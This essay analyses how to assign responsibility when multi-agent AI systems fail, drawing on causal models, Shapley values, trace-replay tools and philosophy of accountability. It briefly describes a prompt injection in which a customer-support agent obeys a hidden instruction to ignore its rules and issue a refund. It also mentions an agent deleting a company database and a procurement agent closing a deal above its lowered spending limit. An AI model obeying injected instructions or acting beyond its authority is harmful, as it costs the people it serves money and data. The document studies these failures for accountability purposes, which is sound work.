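A suggestion that is right one time in three can still save a programmer hours. If the method points to the reading agent's summary, the programmer can compare it with the quotation and see the mistake within a minute. If the suggestion is wrong, the programmer loses that minute and moves on to the next likely step. Repairing a step can also be worthwhile even if it was not the decisive one, since either a better reading agent or a stricter reviewing agent would have prevented the loss.

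Penalties are different because a wrong answer harms someone. Suppose the firm charged every loss to the provider of the agent that EMFA selected. At the method's best agent accuracy of 74.1%, about 26 of every 100 charges would go to the wrong provider, even if all the benchmark's labels were right.

Such mistakes may not average out over many runs. In the trading study, the outside judge wrongly blamed the analyst with the odd data in 36 to 68 of the 85 runs in which someone else was at fault, depending on the model. A firm that ranked its suppliers by how often such a judge blamed them would keep penalising the same innocent supplier.

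Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic aid rather than an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability, and warn against using it without human oversight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the test and the surrounding software before faulting an agent. It also keeps a model's proposal separate from the attribution that a person signs. If the trace does not single out an origin, it leaves the case unresolved and records which observation is missing. It notes that agreement between automated readers does not by itself make an attribution reliable. These precautions are therefore still needed when several models read the trace.

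Even a method that always found the decisive error would identify a cause of the failure without showing who deserves blame. If that error was A's order for 6, A's provider could fairly reply that nobody had given A any information about B.

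## Dividing responsibility when several agents caused the failure together

Removing either A's order or B's would have prevented the overspend, so if investigators have to name one agent, their choice is arbitrary. Philosophers and computer scientists have defined causation in ways that allow for several causes at once, and game theory can be used to assign each cause a share of the responsibility. The calculations are exact, but their results depend on choices that investigators make beforehand.

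### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, which courts also use, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Both orders for 6 are causes under this test, because removing either one leaves a single order within the limit. The same is true of any two orders that are each within the limit but exceed it together.

With three orders, the test can fail. Suppose C also orders goods for 6, which brings the total to 18. Without any one of these orders, the firm would still have spent 12, so according to the test, none of them caused the overspend.

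The test also fails when one cause takes effect before another can. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. Most people would still call her throw the cause.

### Causes that depend on a contingency

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by applying it under a contingency, which means changing some other facts first. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that state how each variable depends on the others. For the three orders, the total is

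*T* = *a* + *b* + *c*,

and the firm overspends if *T* > 10. Under the contingency that C orders nothing, the total is 12 with A's order and 6 without it. A's order therefore counts as a cause, and so do the other two.

If every contingency were allowed, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because whether the bottle shatters depends on it when Suzy does not throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore exclude contingencies that interfere with the process that actually led to the outcome. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and with that fact held fixed, his throw makes no difference.

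The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a similar rule, the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The orders from A and B are together enough to exceed the budget, but B's alone is not, so A's order is a cause. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition.

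*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a stricter version in which investigators may hold other facts as they were but may not change them. Under this version, no single order is a cause of the three-order overspend. Any two orders together are a cause, since the total falls to 6 without them, and each is only "part of a cause". Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that some outcomes can be attributed only to the participating agents as a set.

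The definitions differ most when contributions are unequal. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under the stricter definition. Under the older definitions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped 40 kilograms instead, but not if its only alternative was to dump nothing. Halpern does not think it is clear which answer is right.

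### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use contingencies to measure how much an event mattered. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive and has degree 1.

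In the original purchasing case, nothing else has to change, so both orders have degree 1. With three orders, one of the others has to be removed first, so each has degree 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), a review of work on causality, reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

These degrees cannot serve as shares of a bill, because they add up to 2 for two orders and 1.5 for three. They also reflect only the easiest way to make a cause decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three have degree 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs.

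The degree of responsibility also does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is an actor's expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman who fired the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10.

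Suppose B's information implied a 10% chance that another agent was about to spend 6 from the same budget. B's order would have a degree of responsibility of 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so B's blame is 0.1. If B's instructions mentioned A's order, an investigator could argue that B should have put the chance near 100%, which would raise its blame to nearly 1. Chockler and Halpern allow either standard, and compare the choice to a court case about a doctor who did not know of a drug's side effects but perhaps should have.

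### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total into shares. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. For a failure, let *v*(*S*) be the harm that occurs if the agents in group *S* act as they did and all the others act as they should have. With *n* agents, agent *i*'s share is

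*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in it.

Under the formula, an agent's share is the harm it adds when the agents join one at a time, averaged over all possible sequences. In the original case, the first order does no harm and the second causes the overspend. A and B each come second in half the sequences, so each gets 1/2. With three orders of 6, the second order again takes the total over the limit, and each agent comes second in a third of the sequences, so each gets 1/3.

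The next table compares the measures. In the last row, O's failure to enforce the total counts as a third cause.

| Case | But-for causes | Chockler–Halpern degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of 6 and 6 | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Orders of 6, 6 and 6 | None | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Orders of 8, 3 and 3 | The order for 8 | 1, 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |
| Orders of 6 and 6, with O counted | All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |

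Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend the Shapley value with a theorem. It is the only method that satisfies three conditions:

- the shares add up to the whole;
- renaming the agents changes nothing;
- an agent that contributes at least as much to every group in one case as in another gets at least as large a share.

Anyone who rejects the method must therefore give up at least one of these conditions. The philosopher David Cooper, whom Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, would give up the first. Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes a method that also drops this condition, so its shares need not add up to the total. The method satisfies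 another monotonicity condition that the Shapley value violates.

### Actions that only make harm more likely

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In its example, two self-driving cars reach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Either car stopping would have prevented the crash.

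For each group, *v* is the lowest possible probability of a crash if the cars in the group act as they did and the others do their best to prevent it:

- if both cars try to prevent it, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12;
- if only the second car tries, 0.6;
- if only the first car tries, 0.2;
- if neither tries, 1.

The first car's share is therefore

½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64,

and the second car's is 0.24. Together they account for 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is a risk that neither car could have removed.

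The first car gets the larger share because its braking was more likely to work. That seems fair if the snow explains the difference. But if the second car's owner had neglected its brakes, the neglect would lower that car's share, unless the model also included maintenance as an earlier choice.

Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility. Their method needs a complete model of the system, with known probabilities, in which each agent's choice depends only on the current state. Language-model agents choose actions based on long histories, and nobody knows their probabilities in advance, so an investigator has to estimate them by running the agents again.

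### Estimating shares by running agents again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that does this. To test one step, the software keeps all earlier steps unchanged, lets the model choose again from the same input, and continues the run to the end. It repeats this many times and compares how often the result is bad.

In Shah's example, a message to a customer-support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent decides to comply in one step and calls the refund tool in the next. Because the call only carries out the earlier decision, having the agent choose again at the second step is too late to prevent the refund.

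Choosing again at an early step also leads to new choices at every later step, so even a harmless early step can seem to matter. The software therefore selects the latest step at which a new choice still makes a statistically clear difference. Shah calls this step the point of commitment.

Testing one step at a time gives misleading results when two steps caused the failure together. Suppose a run fails only if both steps go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun. In the run under investigation, both went wrong.

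- If one step stays bad and the model repeats only the other, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%. Each step seems to account for 70 percentage points, or 140 in total.
- If the model repeats both steps, the failure rate is 9%. Restoring one bad step raises it to 30%, so each step seems to account for only 21 points.

The Shapley value averages 70 and 21, which gives each step 45.5 points. The two shares add up to 91 points, the full difference between 100% and 9%.

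Shah tested the software on an artificial model with these properties and a third, irrelevant step. The software estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. In another artificial model, the single-step method correctly found the one decisive step. These tests show that the software calculates correctly when the answer is known, but not how accurately it finds causes in real failures. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools.

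The main difficulty is the number of new runs needed. A 50-step run has about 10<sup>15</sup> groups of steps, and each group would need several runs. Shah's software instead samples random queues until it reaches a fixed budget. A smaller budget makes the shares less certain.

Having the agents choose again would not explain the original overspend. A and B each had instructions to buy and had read "nothing spent", so both would probably order goods costing 6 nearly every time. The total would stay at 12, and the measured effect of each order would be close to zero, even though both orders are but-for causes of the overspend. The method finds choices that could easily have turned out differently, and neither agent made such a choice. Shah's software can also force a different action, edit the history, swap the model or replace a tool's response. An investigator could use it to replace the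 budget figure that B read, but would first have to suspect that the figure mattered.

### Separating decisions from infrastructure faults

An agent's step can look like the cause of a loss when the agent never received the information it needed. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that checks whether a customer's payment has gone through. The payment has settled, but the confirmation message was lost. The agent waits, receives nothing and closes the case, so the customer has paid but never gets the goods. A method that can change only the agent's steps will attribute the loss to one of them, because it cannot test what would have happened if the message had arrived.

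Sharma's method can also repair messages. Let *L*(*p*, *w*) be the loss when an agent follows policy *p* in world *w*. Let *w*<sub>0</sub> be the same world with every message repaired, and *p*\* the best available policy that uses no privileged information. The loss then has three parts:

- the effect of the infrastructure, *L*(*p*, *w*) − *L*(*p*, *w*<sub>0</sub>);
- the effect of the agent's policy, *L*(*p*, *w*<sub>0</sub>) − *L*(*p*\*, *w*<sub>0</sub>);
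- the loss that remains even with the best policy and no faults, *L*(*p*\*, *w*<sub>0</sub>).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the actual loss. In the purchasing case, *w*<sub>0</sub> could be a world in which every agent sees an up-to-date budget. The overspend would count as an infrastructure problem if B then chose a supplier that charged 4, and as a problem with B's policy if B still ordered goods for 6.

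Sharma tested the idea on 545 simulated payment cases with planted causes. Message faults caused the loss in 365 of them. A method limited to the agent's steps blamed the agent in all 365 and attributed $114,383.40 in losses to it. This result was inevitable because the method could not identify a message as the cause, but the experiment gives an estimate of how much loss can be wrongly assigned this way.

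In a separate test, Sharma measured how much of the loss from message faults disappeared after repairing whatever each method had named.

| Method | Loss removed | Replays per case |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the agent's steps | 0% | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 82.4% | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set of messages whose repair removes the loss | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley value | 100% | 280.1 |

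Repairing one message at a time misses both faults when either alone would have caused the loss, just as the but-for test fails for three orders of 6. More generally, the effects of single repairs did not add up to the total in 27.8% of cases. A firm that only wants to fix its system can look for the smallest sufficient set and avoid more than 99% of the replays. It needs the Shapley value only if it also wants to divide the cost.

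Some of the three parts can be negative, so they are not shares in the ordinary sense. For example, one policy shipped goods at the first sign of payment. Message faults slightly reduced its overall losses because it sometimes missed the message that would have led it to ship.

Sharma tested fixed programs instead of language models, which made every replay exact. With a language model, each replay would have to run many times, so the replay counts in the table would be higher. The rates also come from one simulator, so they do not show how often infrastructure causes losses in real payment systems. Sharma modelled the agent-only method on Shah's software, but the comparison does not measure the software itself.

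### How the choice of model changes the shares

Once O's failure to enforce the total counts as a cause, the shares of A and B fall from 1/2 to 1/3 each, even though the orders, the budget and the messages are unchanged. If the firm answers for O and the providers answer for their agents, the firm's share of the loss rises from zero to a third.

How a provider divides its work also affects its share of the loss. Suppose A's provider replaces A with two agents that each order goods for 3. All three orders are now necessary for the overspend, so each gets 1/3. A's provider bears 2/3 of the loss instead of 1/2, even though it has bought the same goods at the same price. Treating its two agents as one participant would restore the original share.

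Investigators also have to decide what they are dividing. In the table's example of orders for 8, 3 and 3, the order for 8 gets two thirds of the responsibility for the fact that the firm overspent. If the investigators instead divide the amount of the overspend, which is 4, the same order's share is 5/3, or about 42% of the total.

The shares also depend on what each agent should have done instead. The calculations so far compare each order with buying nothing. Suppose instead that each agent should have kept to a quota of 5. If only one had done so, the total would still have been too high, at 11, so neither order for 6 is now a but-for cause. Each agent's Chockler–Halpern degree falls from 1 to 1/2, while its Shapley share stays at 1/2. But if A orders 7 and B orders 5, using the quotas for comparison instead of buying nothing changes the Shapley shares from 1/2 each to the whole share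 for A, because B kept to its quota.

### Causing harm without being at fault

Even if everyone agreed on these choices, a causal share would not show who was at fault. Agent A followed its instructions, yet it gets half the responsibility for the overspend, the same share it would get if it had ignored an order to wait. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter for moral judgment.

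Friedenberg and Halpern try to include some of this by considering how hard the harm was to avoid. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects many others to overfish and concludes that holding back alone would achieve nothing. Each one's individual blame is therefore close to zero, although together they are clearly to blame if they could easily have agreed on limits. The blameworthiness of a group is

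*δ* × (*N* − extra cost)/*N*,

where *δ* is how much the group could have lowered the probability of the harm, and *N* determines how heavily the cost of doing so weighs. The Shapley value then divides the blame of the whole group among its members.

Suppose *N* is 10 and O could have prevented the overspend by giving each agent a limit, at a cost of 1. A or B could have prevented it only by leaving its part of the job undone, at a cost of 9. Any group that includes O then has a blameworthiness of 0.9, while A and B have 0.1, whether alone or together. The Shapley value gives O about 0.83 and each purchasing agent about 0.03. This fits the intuition that the problem lay in how O assigned the work, but the result depends on the cost estimates of 1 and 9.

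Norms can also affect which actions count as causes. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock refined the causal definition to include only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. If agents normally carry out their assignments and orchestrators normally enforce shared limits, a world in which A refuses to buy is less normal than the actual one, while a world in which O enforces the total is more normal. Only O's omission then counts as a cause. The definition takes these norms as given, so the parties still have to agree on what O was supposed to do.

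Defenders of these methods accept that the results depend on the model. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model best represents what happened. They point out that people already argue about this in court and elsewhere. With an explicit model, each side has to state whom it counts and what it thinks they should have done, and anyone can then check the calculation.

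This reply is convincing when the parties agree on the model, but the method cannot make them agree. After an overspend, B's provider has a reason to count O as a cause, and the firm has a reason to leave it out. The firm and its providers could avoid this dispute by agreeing in their contracts who counts as a participant, what each must do and which loss they will divide, before anyone knows who will benefit from the formula.

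## Which people and organisations should answer

Even if everyone agreed that O, A and B each caused a third of the overspend, the firm would still have to decide who should answer for it. The candidates include the employee who configured O, the head of purchasing who approved the arrangement, the engineers who built A and B, and a clerk who watched the orders go out. Philosophers disagree about how to choose among them, and some doubt that anyone deserves blame.

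### Many hands

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) named this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson, a political theorist, argues that two common answers, holding whoever is in charge responsible and holding the whole group responsible, both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask what each person caused and whether they acted of their own will.

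The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in the 1990s. Nissenbaum also described three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. The purchasing firm could face all four barriers. Its employees could blame one another, B's provider could reply that every language model makes mistakes, the head of purchasing could say that the AI placed the orders, and both providers' contracts could exclude liability for losses.

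Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that personal responsibility reaches further than this suggests. How far it reaches depends largely on how investigators describe the outcome. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm from an oil spill", but particular people skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, nobody at the firm caused "the failure of automated purchasing", but somebody gave two agents access to one budget without a ledger.

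Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems. In Thompson's view, managers can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, because some kinds of mistake are so common that any competent manager should guard against them. The head of purchasing could not have known that B would look up the budget just before A ordered, but anyone who lets two buyers spend the same money should expect them to order at the same time sooner or later.

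Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit, because the harm from a disaster may be far greater than anything the individuals involved could reasonably answer for, even when investigators add up all their mistakes. Looking for the people who designed the organisation doesn't help much either, because many people usually shaped it over many years. The people who knew about a defect may also not have been the ones with the power to fix it.

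Thompson therefore proposes "prospective design responsibility". After a failure, an independent investigation separates individual mistakes from defects in the structure. The organisation then appoints particular people to monitor the structure and change it when necessary. If they neglect this duty, they can be identified and blamed for the next failure, even if many people contribute to it. Thompson notes the irony that this solution involves even more people, though with more precisely defined duties.

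At the firm, such an overseer would be responsible for how the agents share budgets, not for individual orders. The proposal settles who answers for the second overspend, but does little to settle who answers for the first if the firm had given nobody that job.

### Whether anyone had enough control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias takes the more radical view that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by stating what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no one expects candles to explode.

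Machines that learn while in use break this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The lift's behaviour depends on what it learned in the building, so its manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Building the lift more carefully would not remove such errors, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

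The argument applies to language-model agents even if their models do not change between jobs. B's provider cannot predict what B will do with every quotation it reads, and the firm is even less able to predict this. Under Matthias's principle, neither would be responsible if B bought something absurd.

But people can answer for using a machine even if they can't predict what it will do. Matthias allows for this in a footnote, where he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Likewise, the firm can answer for letting B spend up to 10 without approval. The overspend is an even weaker case for a gap, because the danger came from a shared budget that anyone could see, not from anything the agents had learned.

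Some critics go further and argue that AI creates too much responsibility, rather than too little as Matthias concluded, because many people each answer for the same harm. The employee who configured O, the head of purchasing and both providers could all have asked whether other agents were using the budget. Even if these critics are right, the firm still has to decide whom to ask first.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the supposed gap into four:

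- a culpability gap, when nobody deserves blame;
- a moral accountability gap, when the people involved cannot explain their part to those affected;
- a public accountability gap, when officials cannot explain a decision to the public;
- an active responsibility gap, when people do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm.

These gaps need different remedies. If B does something that no reasonable test would have revealed, there may be a true culpability gap. Matthias compares such cases to a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falling into a hole during a sandstorm, an accident where nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. The firm can still close the accountability gap by keeping good records and naming someone to explain them. It can close the active gap by making someone responsible for shared budgets before the agents start work.

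### Whether a group can answer

Another answer is to hold the group itself responsible, and Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on collective judgments supports this. In the discursive dilemma, a group's majority votes contradict each other, as the invoice reviewers' did. Pettit infers from such cases that a group can be a moral agent in its own right and can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) calls this Pettit's "problem of no hands".

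Suppose those three reviewers were employees. Each judged the evidence honestly, so it would be unfair to blame any one of them for the refusal to pay. The firm can still answer for it, because it chose how to count the votes and can choose a different method next time.

Braham and van Hees consider such conclusions too quick, because one has to examine what each member did before declaring that none is responsible. In the invoice case, somebody wrote or approved the program that counts the votes, and that person may have had good reason to foresee a contradiction.

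Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because penalties against it still fall on its members and individual officials still have to carry out the reforms. Doing so also treats all members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Thompson accepts fines and other sanctions against organisations, but not as a substitute for asking what individuals did.

Holding the team of O, A and B responsible would achieve nothing, because the team has no money and may cease to exist when the job ends. This is true even though the team might be called a group agent, since it also produces joint results that no single agent chose. The firm and the two providers last longer, own assets and can change their procedures, so it is useful to hold each of these companies responsible as a group.

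### The decision to combine the agents

Each order was acceptable on its own, so arguably whoever chose to combine the agents should answer for the combination. Medsker and Virmani (2026) provide a basis for this view in *The accountability vacuum*. They point out that when an agent deletes a company's working database, a person had set its permissions, others had designed its training, and someone had authorised its use. Calling the agent "autonomous" hides these choices, because engineers use the word for a machine that works without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers use it for a being that can follow its own moral principles.

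In the purchasing case, the firm made the choice that mattered most. Neither agent's provider knew about the other agent. Only the firm could have found out that both agents would draw on the same budget of 10, and it also stood to gain from using them together. Within the firm, the person who approved the shared budget should therefore be the first to answer.

Sometimes this person can pass on part of the responsibility. If B's provider advertised that B coordinates its spending with other agents, the firm had reason to rely on that claim. The provider would also have to explain itself if it replaced B's model overnight without telling the firm. Sometimes nobody chose the combination, as when two employees' agents affect each other through a shared file. The firm can then answer for failing to notice the connection, but not for creating it.

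### The nearest human takes the blame

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This person shields the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The clerk who watched the purchasing agents' orders could easily become one, because the clerk saw both orders for 6 and let them pass.

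A scandal at the UK Post Office shows how much harm this can do, although it involved conventional accounting software, not AI. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, had to cover any shortfall that the software, Horizon, showed in their accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. In 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could make it show shortfalls that did not exist, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning convictions.

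The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. But the Post Office kept insisting that the data were accurate. The subpostmasters were responsible for the cash in their branches but could not inspect the software or the detailed records that might have cleared them. If the purchasing firm wants its clerk to answer for an overspend, the clerk must therefore be able to see the audit trail and challenge it.

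Research from 2026 describes milder versions of this position in ordinary offices. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports on a study in which Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management. All of them had used an AI system for decisions at work for at least three months. The study distinguishes three roles that the AI can have:

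- As an *assistant*, it advises a professional, who decides and answers for the decision.
- As an *arbiter*, it makes the decision itself, such as refusing a loan, and the worker has to explain it to the customer.
- As a *manager*, it produces a schedule or allocation that workers may depart from only if they can justify doing so.

The mismatch between authority and accountability was greatest when the AI was an arbiter. Workers in this situation needed reasons they could pass on to customers, including what would have changed the result. They also needed a way to report circumstances the system did not take into account, such as a bankruptcy after a medical emergency. The sixteen interviewees were chosen for contrast, so the study cannot show how common the problem is, and they did not include managers, engineers or customers. But SmarterArticles also describes a multi-year field study in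 banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which similarly found that firms expect workers to defend AI decisions they did not make.

With several agents, the worker may be even further from the decision. A paper in the journal *Digital Society* calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agentic workflow. In the purchasing case, O assigned the work, A and B placed the orders, two validators approved them, and the clerk only watched. At each step, the decision seems to be left to another step, and only the clerk remains to explain it.

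Medsker and Virmani point out that systems sold as autonomous often depend on people who label data or correct mistakes, many of them on short contracts. When such a system fails, these hardly visible workers may be exposed to liability, even though its marketing suggested that nobody was needed to do their job.

### Who can act in each setting

Someone can be responsible for preventing a failure only if they could have done something about it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the weakest set of common rules that binds any two of the interacting agents.

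| Setting | Who can change the whole system | What they can do about overspending |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Add a ledger, test the agents together, stop all of them |
| Several organisations follow agreed rules | The members jointly, or the operator that sets the terms | Require signed records, joint tests, and a delay before purchases become final |
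| Open environment without common rules | Nobody | Each organisation can only limit its own agents and distrust the others |

The purchasing firm seems to belong in the first row, because it deployed both A and B. Reid and colleagues treat an agent that a vendor runs for a customer as one that the two deploy jointly, so using an outside provider does not by itself move the firm out of that row. But if B's provider can refuse to send orders through the ledger, the firm lacks the control that the first row requires. It then has to negotiate rules with the provider, as in the second row, or stop using B. "Organisation" can also mean a department or team, so two departments of the same firm may need formal rules between them.

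The setting can change without any decision by the firm. If a supplier replaces its human salesperson with an agent, A is then dealing with an agent that the firm does not govern.

In Reid and colleagues' example of the second setting, a company sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace to buy servers. The company authorises it to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller's agent has also agreed to the deal, the company cannot simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

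The buyer should answer for the mistaken limit and for an agent that did not check again before committing. The marketplace operator could have required both agents to confirm the terms, or given their principals time to object. If it did neither, it should at least have to explain why. The seller, who had no way of knowing about the new limit, has the least to answer for.

In an open environment, an injured party may not even find out whom to ask. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network of more than 1.5 million AI agents, could find only about 17,000 human principals behind them. No authority can require every agent to have a verified identity, and an agent that cheats can return under another name. This gap in accountability is real, but it comes from anonymity, not from the unpredictable learning that worried Matthias. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded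 standards body could organise an identity system, though none has taken on the task. Until one does, a firm that sends agents into such an environment can still answer for that decision and for the limits it set.

### Naming owners and approving the whole

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. According to SmarterArticles, 72% of the 29 respondents (21 people) agreed or strongly agreed, five disagreed and three were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed that such governance will fail, while Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would rule it out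 only for high-stakes decisions. The panel was small and not a random sample of experts, so the arguments matter more than the percentages.

The article recommends, among other things, naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and governing the whole system rather than the agent, so that developers, deployers and those who defined its use share responsibility. According to SmarterArticles, these two recommendations are in tension because it is much easier to name someone than to divide responsibility in a way that works.

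The firm can follow both recommendations if it names people for different duties. Reid and colleagues want someone to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out, and the controls that constrain it. In the purchasing case, one employee could answer for how A and B are set up, the head of purchasing for the total spent on each job, and an engineer for the ledger. Each provider would name a contact who must explain changes to its agent. The firm should record these names before the first order, as with the owners of rules.

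Somebody also has to approve the agents together. Separate approvals for A and B would repeat the mistake of the separate validators. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents in a closed test environment, arranged as the firm plans to use them, then gradually increasing their number and freedom. Testers should also introduce faults, such as late replies, contradictory results or an agent that stops responding. The most useful test for the purchasing system would give A and B the same budget and let them order at the same moment. It would have revealed the overspend without costing the firm anything.

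Such approval requires many test runs, and the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of agents. Risk assessors may also refuse to approve a general-purpose agent because nobody can list everything it might do. Reid and colleagues mention two alternatives, having an agent submit each plan for approval or gradually extending its freedom as one would an apprentice's. But an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held to account, so the person who extends its freedom has to answer for that decision. The approval should also state which agents it covers, because if the firm later adds C, nobody has approved the new combination.

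### Reviews without a culprit

Many engineers prefer incident reviews that do not look for someone to punish, because people who fear punishment may hide what they know. Such reviews suit collective errors well, since there may be no culprit. Reviewers who insist on finding one are likely to blame a junior employee.

Thompson's account of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how such a review can go wrong. The commission chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have destroyed it. In its report, it instead described general causes, such as a failure of imagination, and wrote that information "was not shared" without saying who should have shared it. Readers therefore could not tell which offices needed to change. Thompson argues that investigators must establish who did what even if nobody deserves punishment,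 because they cannot redesign a job without knowing what its holder decided and what alternatives were available.

A review of the overspend can meet both concerns by naming roles and decisions while leaving discipline to a separate process. It could find, for example, that the head of purchasing approved a shared budget on the assumption that O enforced the total, while the employee who configured O assumed that the validators did. This is more useful than finding that "the two agents did not coordinate", which is too vague to act on. Even if neither person was careless, the firm learns that it must assign this check to someone. If the review finds that someone concealed a known fault, as happened at the Post Office, the firm can no longer cite the lack of a culprit as a reason not to blame anyone.

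### Owners without control

The main objection to named owners is that they may become crumple zones themselves. A firm can name an employee as the owner, give that person no power over the agents, and dismiss them after a failure. The executives who chose the system would then be less likely to be held accountable than if no owner had been named.

Owners also cannot watch everything. Reid and colleagues explain that people who review too many requests start to trust the machine and approve by reflex. Davenport (2026) suggests in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that humans can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and would outlaw large swarms. That estimate is not based on measurement, and it applies to people who try to follow everything the agents do. The owner of a spending ledger doesn't have to do this, because the ledger can block any order that would break the limit, however many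 agents there are. The difficulty remains for goals that software cannot check exactly, such as buying suitable parts.

The objection is therefore convincing when the owner has the title but no real control, and the firm can check for this in advance. The owner should be able to refuse to start the system, stop it during a run, read its complete records, and demand changes from the providers or end their contracts. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for human reviewers and slowing the agents down when the workload exceeds it. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewers catch. If the clerk misses most of them at the normal pace of work, the firm knows that the clerk's approval offers little protection, and it should not blame the clerk for the next mistake.

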